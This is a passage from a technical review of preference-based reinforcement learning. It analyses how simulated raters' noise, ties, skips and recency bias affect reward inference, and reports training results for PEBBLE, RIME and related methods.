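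Another solution would be to let the rater compare gambles over whole episodes. Skalse and colleagues show that a noiseless rater's preferences between such gambles would determine the returns up to a constant and a scale. B-Pref's rater, however, sees only outcomes that have already happened. Knox and colleagues prove that if a rater judged segments by regret, meaning how far their actions fall short of the best available ones, its labels would identify the best policies even without noise.

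### Why some guarantees assume noisy preferences

Some methods skip the reward function and look for the policy whose behaviour wins the most comparisons. Even with a perfect rater, this can favour a policy with a lower average reward. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, describe one policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and another that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average but loses 90% of the comparisons.

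They also prove that a perfect rater's preferences between policies can form a cycle, as in the familiar example of non-transitive dice. Suppose one policy earns 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second earns 1, 6 or 8, and a third earns 3, 5 or 7. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairings.

Xu and colleagues therefore base their guarantee on the assumption that, despite the noise, a better policy wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to its lead in average return. This holds if the rater's probability of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with its lead in return, which a softmax on returns approximates when β is small. In the rare-prize example, a softmax rater with β = 1 prefers the better policy's behaviour 52.1% of the time (original calculation). Once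 β exceeds about 22, the share drops below half and the worse policy wins.

Noise is unnecessary in some environments. Xu and colleagues show that their assumption also holds if actions have no random effects and the rater prefers the higher return with the same probability, above one half, in every comparison, as Oracle and Mistake both do. Tasks without randomness are therefore easier for methods that count wins, provided the rater can judge behaviour through to the end of an episode.

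Similar arguments appear in work on language models, where one way of responding has to suit many different prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always choose the best model from rankings alone, because rankings don't show how much a gain on one prompt is worth compared with a loss on another. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons, the best achievable model can be better than the one an algorithm selects by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies available. It also shows that a small number of numerical ratings are enough to keep this factor bounded.

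### Longer segments reveal more than the order of steps

Knox and colleagues give a second example in which nothing is random. Following their construction, suppose an agent can leave at once for a reward of −10 or take a route of two steps that earn −4 each. The route totals −8, so it is better. If each step earned −6, the route would total −12 and leaving would be better. In both cases, a perfect rater that compares single steps prefers a step on the route to leaving, so its labels can't show which choice is right. Knox and colleagues extend the example to segments of any fixed length by making the route longer.

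These examples work because they offer the rater very few kinds of segment. A perfect rater can reveal more if the segments are varied, as an original calculation shows. Suppose a walking robot's steps are bad, mediocre or good, with rewards of 0, m and 1. A clip of 50 mediocre steps has a return of 50m, and a clip with k good steps and 50 − k bad ones has a return of k. If the learner has clips with every value of k, it can find where the rater starts to prefer the mixed clip. If the rater prefers the mediocre clip at k = 30 and the mixed clip at k = 31, then m is between 0.60 and 0.62. Rankings alone can show how much individual steps are worth relative to each other, because the rater is ranking sums of rewards.

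Skalse and colleagues prove that, in some environments, a noiseless ranking of all possible clips determines the reward up to scale. In others, the ranking is consistent with any change to the reward that keeps the order of the single-step rewards and leaves zero rewards at zero. Robots that move continuously and produce thousands of different clips are probably closer to the first case. Longer clips wouldn't help in the 11-or-9 gamble, because no clip there mixes outcomes.

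### A constant that the labels never show

Knox and colleagues show that the labels can fail to reveal a task's goal, because adding a constant to every reward changes no preference. In a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy takes the shortest path. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth 1, so the best policy avoids the goal and keeps walking. The labels for the two tasks are identical, and softmax noise doesn't help distinguish them, because the log-odds depend only on the difference between returns.

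The problem arises when episodes can vary in length. If all episodes are equally long, the constant adds the same total to every policy's return and doesn't affect which policy is best. In Knox and colleagues' grid worlds, where episodes end when the agent reaches a goal, learning from segment returns did very badly without a workaround, whether the preferences were human or synthetic. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often fix the length of episodes.

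Episodes in B-Pref's Walker task last 1,000 steps, which divide into exactly 20 segments of 50. Softmax labels on all segments would reveal each segment's return up to one common constant, and so each episode's return up to 20 times that constant. Because this shift is the same for every episode, the labels would fully determine the ranking of policies. They would not determine the choice between leaving at once and taking two steps along the route. Softmax labels on single steps would show that a step on the route is worth 6 more than leaving. Rewards of −4 per step and −10 for leaving fit that gap and favour the route, which totals −8. Rewards of −14 and −20 also fit it but favour leaving, because the route then totals −28. Both calculations are original.

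Preference labels would reveal a constant c added to the reward if the segments being compared had different numbers of steps before the episode ended. For example, if an episode ends after 10 steps and its clip is padded with 40 steps that always earn zero, adding c to every real step raises this clip's return by 10c and the return of a full 50-step clip by 50c. This changes how often a softmax rater prefers one clip to the other.

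### An unknown β, and an unknown formula

If the learner doesn't know β, it can recover only the product of β and the reward. This is usually harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. For this reason, Knox and colleagues leave β out of most of their formulas. The scale matters if the agent is also rewarded for something else. PEBBLE trains its agents with an algorithm that adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, and doubling the learned reward makes that bonus half as important relative to the reward. Skalse and colleagues find that changing the reward's scale can change the policies trained with such a bonus.

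Not knowing the shape of the formula is more serious. The link function is the curve that turns a gap in return into a probability, and for a softmax rater it is the S-shaped logistic curve. Wang and colleagues construct three outcomes for which the rater prefers the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these frequencies with returns of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different curve, which is straight for small gaps and flatter for large ones, fits them equally well with returns of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

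Now offer the agent a choice between the second outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the first with probability 0.61 and the third otherwise. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the first set of returns and 0.005 under the second, so the best action depends on which curve is right, and no number of labels can settle it. (The printed proof gives the first outcome a probability of 0.39, at which both sets favour the certain outcome. The argument works with the two probabilities exchanged.)

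Zhao and colleagues make a related criticism of relying on the softmax. They accept that softmax noise would provide enough information to find the best policy, but consider the noise model largely unverifiable in practice. They also show that a different Bradley-Terry model, in which an option's strength is its utility rather than the exponential of its utility, doesn't help in their language-model setting. Labels there reveal only the ratios between the utilities of answers to the same prompt, so a prompt with answers worth 1 and 2 looks the same as one with answers worth 0.1 and 0.2. B-Pref's rater can compare any two segments, which would put all the ratios on one scale. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) aims for guarantees that require no particular curve, only that a higher return makes an option more likely to be preferred.

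Even when the curve is known, it can be too flat for the reward to be learned in practice. Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method that requires a number of queries proportional to 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve over the range of possible gaps. For 50-step Walker clips and β = 1, the gap can be almost 50, where the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the guarantee requires more than 10⁴³ queries. This worst case applies to a method that compares everything with one fixed reference, whereas a learner that compares segments of similar quality stays on the steep part of the curve.

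### Undoing known flips

Random flips mix each preference with its reverse, a form of noise that *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also uses to represent disagreement between annotators. Since B-Pref's flipped probability is P′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)P, a learner that knows ε can solve for the original:

$$P = \frac{P' - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the rater labels clip A as better 68.5% of the time. The formula recovers P = 73.1%, and dividing the log-odds of P by β gives the true gap of 0.1. As ε approaches 0.5, small errors in the measured frequency become large errors in P. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels are equally likely to favor either clip. At ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 1.6 times as many labels to measure a nearly even preference as precisely as it could with ε = 0.

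Flipped labels increase the number of labels needed far more when preferences are nearly certain. To distinguish a prize of 11 from one of 9 at β = 1, the learner relied on mistakes that happen once in thousands of queries. With ε = 0.1, flips happen once in ten queries and obscure those mistakes, so the number of labels needed rises from 50,000 to about 130 million. At β = 0.24, it rises only from 600 to 1,700.

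B-Pref's Mistake rater errs with the same probability ε whatever the gap in return, so its errors give no information about the size of the gap. Repeating a query still shows which return is higher, because with ε = 0.1 the majority of five labels is wrong less than 1% of the time. Repetition also reveals ε, since every pair with unequal returns has the same expected split of 90 to 10.

### Skipped queries remove evidence, and ties set limits

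B-Pref's rater skips a query based only on the two segments' returns, not on the random choice it would otherwise have made. The remaining labels are therefore as reliable as before, but they are a selected sample that excludes every pair in which both segments have low returns.

For the Skip rater, whose β is infinite, this removes all evidence about which of two poor segments is better. If the threshold is 4.5, the rater will prefer a segment with a return of 40 to one of 0.2 and to one of 4.4, but its labels give no evidence that 4.4 is better than 0.2. A robot that can only fall over therefore gets no guidance on which kind of fall is closer to standing. A softmax rater with a skip threshold would lose less information in principle, because it chooses a poor segment over a good one slightly more often when the poor one is less poor. At β = 1, however, it would choose a segment with a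 return of 4.4 over one of 40 only about once in 3 × 10¹⁵ queries.

The skips contain information that the standard learner discards. Adding a constant to every reward changes which queries the rater skips, even though it changes no preference. If the learner knows the threshold in units of reward, it can therefore use the skips to determine this constant, which it can't learn from comparisons alone.

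For an otherwise perfect rater, ties add a rough measure of distance to the ranking, because each label shows whether the gap between the two options reaches the tie threshold. In the gamble, a tie threshold of 10 would separate the two tasks immediately, because the rater would prefer a prize of 11 to the safe outcome but call a prize of 9 a tie. With a threshold of 1, the rater would prefer the prize in both cases, so the labels would not separate the tasks.

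Ties can also determine the reward's scale when a softmax rater's β is unknown. At the smallest gap for which the rater states a preference, the log-odds equal β times the tie threshold, so a learner that knows the threshold can calculate β. This doesn't work for B-Pref's adaptive thresholds if the learner knows only the fraction κ, because those thresholds grow in proportion to the rewards.

### Undoing the weight on recent steps

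If the learner knows γ, it can apply the same weights to its own reward model when it predicts labels. When γ = 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip has very little influence, but the same state and action may come last in another clip, where they carry full weight. If the rater chooses by softmax and enough clips overlap, the learner can recover the rewards of individual steps up to a constant. If β is infinite, as in the Myopic rater, it can recover only the order of the weighted returns.

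If the learner doesn't know γ, it may be unable to separate the weights from the rewards. In the earlier example, clip A earned 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and a rater with γ = 0.9 preferred clip B. A rater that weights all steps equally would behave identically if clip A earned 0.729, 0.648, 0.09 and 0, and clip B's rewards were scaled by the same weights. When each state always appears at the same position in a clip, both explanations fit all the labels, but which clip is better for the task depends on which explanation is true.

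Clips cut at arbitrary times can make γ recoverable. Suppose the learner has all four two-step clips that can be made from steps x and y. Replacing x with y in the last position changes the weighted return by the difference between their rewards, and replacing it in the first position changes the return by γ times that difference. The learner can infer both changes from softmax labels and divide the second by the first to get γ. B-Pref cuts its clips from different points in an episode, so γ is recoverable in principle, but only by a learner that includes it as an unknown in its model of the rater.

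## Theory and simulation: when the learner assumes the wrong rater

Most of the calculations so far gave the learner the rater's exact formula. In practice, the learner nearly always fits a plain softmax over summed reward, regardless of who or what supplied the labels. With unlimited labels on one pair of segments, the learner's loss is lowest when its predicted probability equals the observed frequency, so the learned gap in return equals the log-odds of the labels. This matches the true gap, up to scale, only if the rater chooses by softmax on the plain sum. The calculations below are original unless the text names a source, and they use β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

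### Flips put a ceiling on the learned gap

With a flip probability of ε, the rater never labels the better segment as better more than 1 − ε of the time, however far ahead it is. The log-odds therefore can't exceed

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

which is ln 9, or about 2.2, when ε = 0.1. A learner that ignores flips shrinks small gaps by about a fifth and large ones much more. It learns a gap of 0.78 where the true gap is 1, 2.05 where it is 4, and 2.20 where it is 40.

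This compression distorts trade-offs. Suppose a safe action returns 0, and a risky one returns 30 a fifth of the time and −5 otherwise. The risky action is better, since it averages 2. The learner sees labels that compare each risky outcome with the safe one, and infers returns of 2.20 and −2.14 instead of 30 and −5. The risky action then appears to average −1.27, so the agent avoids it.

Even the order of the segments can come out wrong if the comparisons are sparse. For example, five segments might have returns of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 31. The learner has plenty of labels comparing 0 with 10, 10 with 20, and 20 with 30, but its only labels for the best segment compare it with the worst. Each of these four comparisons splits about 90 to 10, so the learned returns in each pair differ by 2.2. The first four segments get learned returns of 0, 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6, and the fifth gets 2.2, which puts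 the best segment level with the second worst. If every pair had the same number of labels, the order would come out right, because the softmax model then ranks segments by how many comparisons they win.

### Modelling random answers, or smoothing the labels

Christiano and colleagues accounted for rater errors in the learner by assuming that 10% of answers are random. This is equivalent to flipping 5% of answers, since both turn the softmax probability P into 0.05 + 0.9P. The assumed flip rate is half that of B-Pref's Mistake rater. Their loss uses this expression instead of the plain softmax probability. The result is a mixture likelihood, since each label could have come from a softmax choice or a coin toss. Label smoothing, which Lee and colleagues tested in B-Pref, instead keeps the plain softmax and changes the label from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.05).

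The two methods each keep a different probability between 0.05 and 0.95. The mixture limits how often the learner expects to see a given label without limiting the learned gap, while smoothing limits the gap itself. The table shows the gap each learner would infer from unlimited labels by a softmax rater with ε = 0.1.

| True gap | Plain softmax | Smoothed labels | Mixture, ε = 0.05 | Mixture, ε = 0.1 |
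|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.71 | 2.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.83 | 10 |

Smoothing makes the compression worse. Its effect on the average label is the same as flipping another 5% of labels, which raises the total flip rate from 10% to 14% and lowers the ceiling to 1.8. A mixture with the correct ε recovers every gap, and a mixture with half the correct ε still does better than the plain softmax.

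The methods also react differently to a single wrong label. Suppose the learned gap favours one segment by 6, and a label then favours the other. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the label changes the learned gap, is 0.998 under the plain softmax and still 0.948 with smoothing. Under the mixture with ε = 0.05 it is 0.043, so the learner mostly treats the label as an error.

The mixture is harmful if the learner becomes confident in the wrong order early in training, because the learner then dismisses correct labels as readily as wrong ones. Smoothing is still useful when labels are few and mostly correct, since it stops the learner from inflating the gap between two segments just because one has won every comparison so far.

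### Whether a reward function can explain flipped labels

A reward function that ranks the two segments the other way would perfectly explain a single flipped label. But flips can also produce a contradictory set of labels, such as two labels that rank the same segments in opposite orders. If the learner assumes a perfect rater, no reward function can explain such a set.

A softmax learner can accommodate contradictory labels, because it gives every possible answer some probability, but it can't always match their frequencies. The Mistake rater splits 90 to 10 on every pair with unequal returns. For three segments X, Y and Z in descending order of return, the log-odds of X over Y and of Y over Z are both 2.2, so a softmax would require 4.4 for X over Z, but the labels give 2.2 again. With equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, the best compromise is a gap of 1.63 between neighbours,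 which predicts 84% for X over Y and for Y over Z, and 96% for X over Z. The learned returns are in the right order, but they are evenly spaced even if the true returns are 100, 1 and 0. A learner that models the flips can match all three frequencies, because it predicts a 90 to 10 split for any large gap.

*Residual Reward Models* shows how much flipped labels can hurt training. When a robot arm had to press a button, an existing method called Meta-Reward-Net succeeded 16.0% of the time with 10% of the labels wrong, and 2.3% of the time with 15% wrong. Going from 10% to 15% lowers the ceiling only from 2.2 to 1.7, so compression alone probably doesn't explain the drop. More likely, a neural network trained on limited labels learns to reproduce individual wrong ones. *Residual Reward Models* sets part of the reward in advance, for example as a hand-written measure of distance, and learns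 only a bounded correction from the labels. This raised success to 98.8% with 10% of the labels wrong and 46.0% with 15% wrong.

### Equal weights for a rater who favours the end

The learner's usual formula gives all steps in a clip the same weight, so it can't reproduce the labels of a rater who discounts earlier steps. For example, one clip might have a bad step followed by a good one, and another the same two steps in reverse. Any reward function that depends only on the state and action gives both clips the same total, so the learner predicts an even split. B-Pref's Myopic rater prefers the clip that ends with the good step every time. The loss on this pair therefore never falls below 0.69, however many labels the learner gets.

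Random cropping reduces the problem. If the system cuts clips from random points in an episode, the same step comes first in some clips and last in others. With γ = 0.9 and 50-step clips, the step's weight varies from 0.006 to 1 and averages 0.2. This average is the same for every step that can land in any position, which in a 1,000-step episode means the 902 steps from the 50th to the 951st. If the rest of the clip is unrelated to the step, the learner recovers about a fifth of each such step's reward, which is correct up to scale, and the variation in weight acts as noise. Steps nearer the ends of the episode can land in only some positions. The first step, for example, can only come first in a clip, and the last step can only come last.

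Cropping is also unnecessary if the reward barely changes within a clip. A robot that walks steadily for 50 steps ranks the same among steady walkers whether the rater sums the rewards or discounts them.

The difficulty is that neighbouring steps in a real episode are related. Suppose the walking robot earns 1 per step on its feet and 0 on the floor. If it gets up halfway through a clip, the discounted return is 9.28, close to the maximum of 9.95, but if it falls halfway through, the return is 0.67. Both clips contain 25 walking steps, so the learner can account for the difference only by adding a reward at the moment of getting up and a penalty at the moment of falling. Averaged over all the places where the change could occur, the added reward and penalty are about +3.2 and −3.2, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary walking step.

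The error does little harm to the policy in this example. The bonus and the penalty cancel whenever the robot falls and gets up again, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle, and steady walking remains best. If an agent did something it couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off a table, it would receive an extra penalty worth 16 good steps with no bonus to offset it.

Putting the discount into the learner's formula would remove the mismatch. Christiano and colleagues wrote in a footnote that using an explicit discount within the clip or inferring the rater's discount would be just as reasonable.

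### Ties and skips are milder mismatches

A learner that treats a tie as an even split assumes that the two segments have equal returns, but B-Pref's Equal rater reports a tie whenever the gap is below a threshold. Suppose three segments have returns of 0, 3 and 6, and the threshold is 4.5. The rater reports a tie for both neighbouring pairs but prefers 6 to 0. No set of returns fits all three answers exactly, but with equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit puts a gap of 0.76 between neighbours, which preserves the correct order and even spacing. The ties also keep the fitted gap finite, whereas with a perfect rater's labels it would grow without limit.

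Skipping queries leaves the learner with less evidence about poor segments, but the remaining labels are as reliable as before, so the learner doesn't misinterpret them.

### Assuming too high or too low a β

A wrong β only rescales the learned reward, unless something else fixes the scale. In *Residual Reward Models*, for example, the part of the reward known in advance has a normalised scale, and the learned correction at each step must lie between −1 and 1.

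In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues fixed the scale of the reward, so the learner couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling it. Their agent moves around a grid of 10 by 10 coloured tiles. The unknown reward gives each of four colours a value, and the four values form a vector of length 1. The learner starts with 1,000 candidate rewards and computes their exact probabilities after each piece of feedback, which can be a comparison, a demonstration, or a decision about when to stop the agent. One version of the learner assumes β = 1, a second knows the true β, and a third estimates it beforehand from feedback about known rewards. The researchers scored each version by how much true reward the agent lost by following the inferred reward.

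When the simulated person was much noisier than β = 1 implies, the default learner did clearly worse than the other two. Estimating β worked almost as well as knowing it. When the person was more reliable than the learner assumed, the mistake did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β if no good estimate is available.

For example, suppose the rater wrongly picks a segment whose return is 3 lower than the other's, and the learner is comparing the true reward with a rival that makes the chosen segment's return 3 higher. This answer multiplies the rival's likelihood relative to the true reward's by 1.35 if the learner assumes β = 0.1, by 20 if it assumes β = 1, and by about 10 trillion if it assumes β = 10. In the last case, no realistic number of ordinary answers about smaller gaps will outweigh that answer. Ghosal and colleagues prove in general that, after a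 wrong answer, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with the assumed β.

They also state that if the person is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. The printed proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax, and the statement isn't true in general. With an assumed β of 1, a true reward gap of 0.1 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.525, but a rival reward with a gap of 1 gives it 0.731. The advice to guess a low β still holds, because the true reward always gives a correct answer a probability of at least one half. One correct answer can therefore favour a rival over the true reward by at most a factor of two.

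In an appendix, Ghosal and colleagues report that underestimating β left the agent's performance about the same but made the four inferred values less accurate.

The same paper has the closest test here to a recency mismatch. The simulated person compares trajectories by softmax on discounted returns, while the learner assumes plain sums. Fitting β improved the inferred reward substantially, but even with the correct discount, the learner could recover the reward only over a narrow range of discounts. A discount usually shrinks later rewards, whereas the one in B-Pref's Myopic rater shrinks earlier ones, so this test covers the opposite bias. A lower β helps by making the learner less certain about labels that don't fit its model, but it doesn't correct how the learner weights earlier and later rewards.

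Most of their other tests of bias used demonstrations. When one simulated person both undervalued the future and paid too much attention to the most intense reward, the agent lost 37% of the achievable reward with the default β, 11% with a fitted β and 5% with a correct model of both biases. Fitting β didn't help with simulated people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes.

Ghosal and colleagues then asked seven people to give five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. They estimated each person's β from four of the functions and tested the learner on the fifth. The fitted β helped with demonstrations, which people gave at six steps per second while controlling an agent that kept sliding if they did nothing. It made no difference for comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. They had unlimited time, and the screen showed the value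 of each colour and how many steps each trajectory spent on it, so answering was close to doing arithmetic. The result doesn't show that people would be as reliable when watching clips of a robot without knowing its reward.

### Raters who differ in β

Experiments often pool labels from several people, and no single β describes a pool of softmax raters who differ in reliability. If half the labels come from a rater with β = 1 and half from one with β = 0.1, a learner that assumes β = 1 for all of them infers a reward gap of 0.52 when the true gap is 1, and 1.86 when it is 10. The pooled labels look like those of a single rater who makes random errors. If one rater in ten answers at random and the other nine choose by softmax with the same β, the pool follows exactly the formula that Christiano and colleagues assumed for a single rater.

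A learner that knows who gave each label and how reliable each rater is can exploit the differences in reliability. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) simulated 21 raters with known values of β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The raters compared pairs of restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly, and the learner inferred how much each feature was worth. For each random pair, the learner chose the rater whose answer it expected to reduce its error most. The experiment had 100 runs of 100 queries each.

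This strategy beat always asking the most reliable rater, asking one at random, and always asking the rater with β = 1. The learner began with reliable raters, who quickly showed which restaurant in a pair was better. It later moved to less reliable ones, whose occasional mistakes showed how close the two restaurants were. Barnett and colleagues' result matches what the theory of softmax noise predicts about the size of gaps.

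The advantage depends on knowing both β and the type of error. If a rater also flips answers by accident, a learner that assumes pure softmax takes each flip as evidence that the two options are close in value. The advantage also depends on the scale of the rewards. Two random restaurants in this experiment typically differ by about 30 units of reward, and at that gap even the least reliable rater with a β above zero (β = 0.2) errs only about once in 400 answers. Most of the information in mistakes therefore came from the minority of pairs with nearly equal rewards.

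### Biased planners: a wrong model can be worse than no evidence

The strongest warning about wrong models comes from research on learning from demonstrations. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people whose reward a learner infers from their actions. A rational planner values a state by the best available combination of immediate reward and expected future value. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time to make the simulated people noisy, optimistic, loss-averse, short-sighted or biased in other ways. They tested these people in 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards, and calculated the learner's beliefs exactly.

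When the learner knew the bias, every type of bias except one based on prospect theory (in which losses count for more than gains) had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. In a simulated driving task, the learner watched a car merge and had to infer which of four rewards the driver had. It was scored by log loss, which is lower when the learner gives the true reward a higher probability. Guessing with no evidence scores 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four rewards, and the learner scored 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough, which lowered the score to 0.690.

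The benefit disappeared when the learner assumed softmax noise with β = 10 instead of the true bias. Sometimes the learner's beliefs were worse than before it had seen any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the learner infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. The loss from using the wrong model was far greater than the differences between the biases.

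Chan and colleagues found that in many cases a learner that assumed the right type of human bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed softmax noise. This also held when the person discounted future reward too steeply and the learner assumed they planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, or the other way round.

These results don't directly apply to B-Pref's Myopic rater, despite the similar name. Chan and colleagues use "myopic" for a person who doesn't plan far enough ahead, whereas B-Pref's Myopic rater gives too little weight to the beginning of a clip that has already finished. Many planning errors don't affect comparisons. As Ghosal and colleagues point out, a person who misjudges how actions change the environment will give poor demonstrations but can still compare two completed trajectories correctly.

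### When small errors in the model stay small

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one result in favor of this and one against it, again for demonstrations. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

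The negative result holds for any environment with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations. However small the allowed divergence from the learner's model, a person could stay within it in every state and under every reward, and the squared error in the inferred reward could still be more than half its largest possible value. This person's behaviour differs from the model only in a tiny neighbourhood of the actions that the learner observes. In the paper's example, the person is a billion times more inclined than the model predicts to choose an action very close to the observed one, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. The overall divergence stays small because the neighbourhood is so narrow, but all the learner's evidence comes from inside it.

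Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely. For their positive result, they assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, for both the real person and the model. Roughly, this means that once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence over the states the person visits, where c measures the strength of the curvature. For short-sighted planning, the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the assumed discount.

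The experiments are consistent with this. In three grid worlds and three versions of a spacecraft-landing game, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward. Ten people also played the landing game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these people. As they gradually changed the learner's model of the player from a near-optimal pilot into this imitation, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank.

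The positive theorem guarantees little for comparisons. Under a plain softmax, the curvature almost vanishes when one segment is far better than the other, so for 50-step clips c can be tiny and the bound very loose. If the softmax rater also flips labels at random, even rarely, the theorem's condition fails and it gives no guarantee. As a segment gets worse relative to the other, the log of its probability of being labelled better levels off at ln ε, whereas a concave function that has started to fall must keep falling.

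## Training experiments with simulated raters

The calculations so far mostly assume unlimited labels and a learner that fits them as well as its formula allows. A real learner has a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of labels, its neural network can memorise individual mistakes, and the policy it trains determines which clips the rater sees next. Researchers measure how much an error matters under these conditions by training agents on the labels and scoring the agents on the true reward.

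### B-Pref's results

Lee and colleagues trained agents with all six raters on Walker, Quadruped and the two robot-arm tasks. They compared two methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO.

PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without labels, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips the rater sees are varied. It then trains the policy on all stored behaviour and recalculates the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.

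PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. It learns only from the current policy's behavior, so it needs more simulator time but works better with a reward that keeps changing.

Lee and colleagues gave both methods the exploration phase to make the comparison fair. Both methods also chose queries by disagreement, training three reward models and sending the rater the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Lee and colleagues ran each combination of method, task and rater ten times and averaged the scores over the middle half of the runs.

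PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, and by a wide margin on the robot arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two raters that make random errors. With Oracle, it made little difference whether the learner asked more of its questions early or late in training.

Lee and colleagues published these results as plots. *RIME* reports numbers for five of the six raters. They come from new runs of PEBBLE on three of the same kinds of robot and on a new task, hammering a screw into a wall. The table shows average final returns for the walking tasks, where the maximum is 1,000, and success rates for the arm tasks, over five runs each.

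| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake (10% flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
| Button press | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93.1% |
| Hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 37% |

Flipping one label in ten reduced the agent's return by 15% on Walker and 53% on Quadruped. The Myopic rater reduced return by 13% on Walker but not at all on Quadruped, which fits the earlier calculation that random cropping removes much of the harm from recency weighting. The hammer results vary too much between runs to rank the raters, with a standard deviation of 34 to 45 percentage points.

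These reruns leave out Stoc, so its effect is known only from the plots.

Label smoothing hardly helped. Lee and colleagues tried it in five runs of PEBBLE on Walker, with 500 queries to the Mistake rater, and found marginal gains. *RIME* tested it with 30% of labels flipped. The average return was 425 with smoothing and 431 without it on Walker, and 117 with it and 125 without it on Quadruped. With smoothing, the success rate rose from 22% to 28% on the button task and fell from 9% to 4% on the hammer task. These results agree with the calculation that smoothing lowers the ceiling on learned gaps, which is already only ln 9 when 10% of labels are flipped.

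### How ties and skips can beat perfect labels

Equal and Skip gave better results on Quadruped than Oracle, even though Oracle never makes a mistake or withholds an answer. The difference could partly be luck. In the reruns, Skip led Oracle by 156 points, or about 1.7 standard errors, and Equal led by 123 points, or 1.2 standard errors. The advantage also disappeared when Meta-Reward-Net replaced PEBBLE, with averages of 683 for Oracle, 667 for Equal and 653 for Skip. However, Lee and colleagues had found the same pattern on Quadruped in ten earlier runs, so chance doesn't explain the difference very well.

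Ties can help because they keep the learner from exaggerating small differences in return. If two Quadruped clips have returns of 40.0 and 40.1, Oracle prefers the second, and a network trained on only 2,000 labels may learn that the second way of walking is much better when the two are nearly identical. A tie instead pulls the predicted difference towards zero.

Pairs like this are common because the learner selects them. When Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing queries on Quadruped, the Equal rater declared more ties when the learner chose pairs with uncertain predictions than when it chose pairs at random. The agents that received more ties still achieved higher returns. Choosing pairs to cover as many states as possible did no better than choosing at random.

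Skips need a different explanation, since a skipped query gives the learner no label. The ranking of poor clips may matter little once the robot can walk. A network that doesn't have to reproduce that ranking might fit the remaining labels better, each of which involves at least one reasonably good clip. No experiment here tests this, but one could delete the same number of Oracle's labels at random and check whether the agent improves as much.

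### RIME: a filter for random flips

Because Mistake did so much damage, later work has concentrated on random flips. *RIME* proposes a method of the same name that adds a filter to PEBBLE. It works as follows:

1. During the exploration phase, the reward model learns to predict the agent's bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. PEBBLE's reward model has no such preparation. RIME also keeps the network that estimates future reward, which PEBBLE resets at this point.
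2. After each round of queries, the learner calculates the loss of every label it has collected. The loss is high if the reward model considered the rater's answer unlikely.
3. It trusts labels whose loss is below a threshold τ.
4. It reverses labels whose loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gave the rater's answer a probability below 1 in 1,000.
5. It trains the reward model on the trusted and reversed labels, leaves out the rest for now, and recalculates the threshold.

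The threshold is

$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho + w s$$

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and w falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term makes the filter more lenient early on and when the agent starts doing something new, since the model's predictions are then less reliable.

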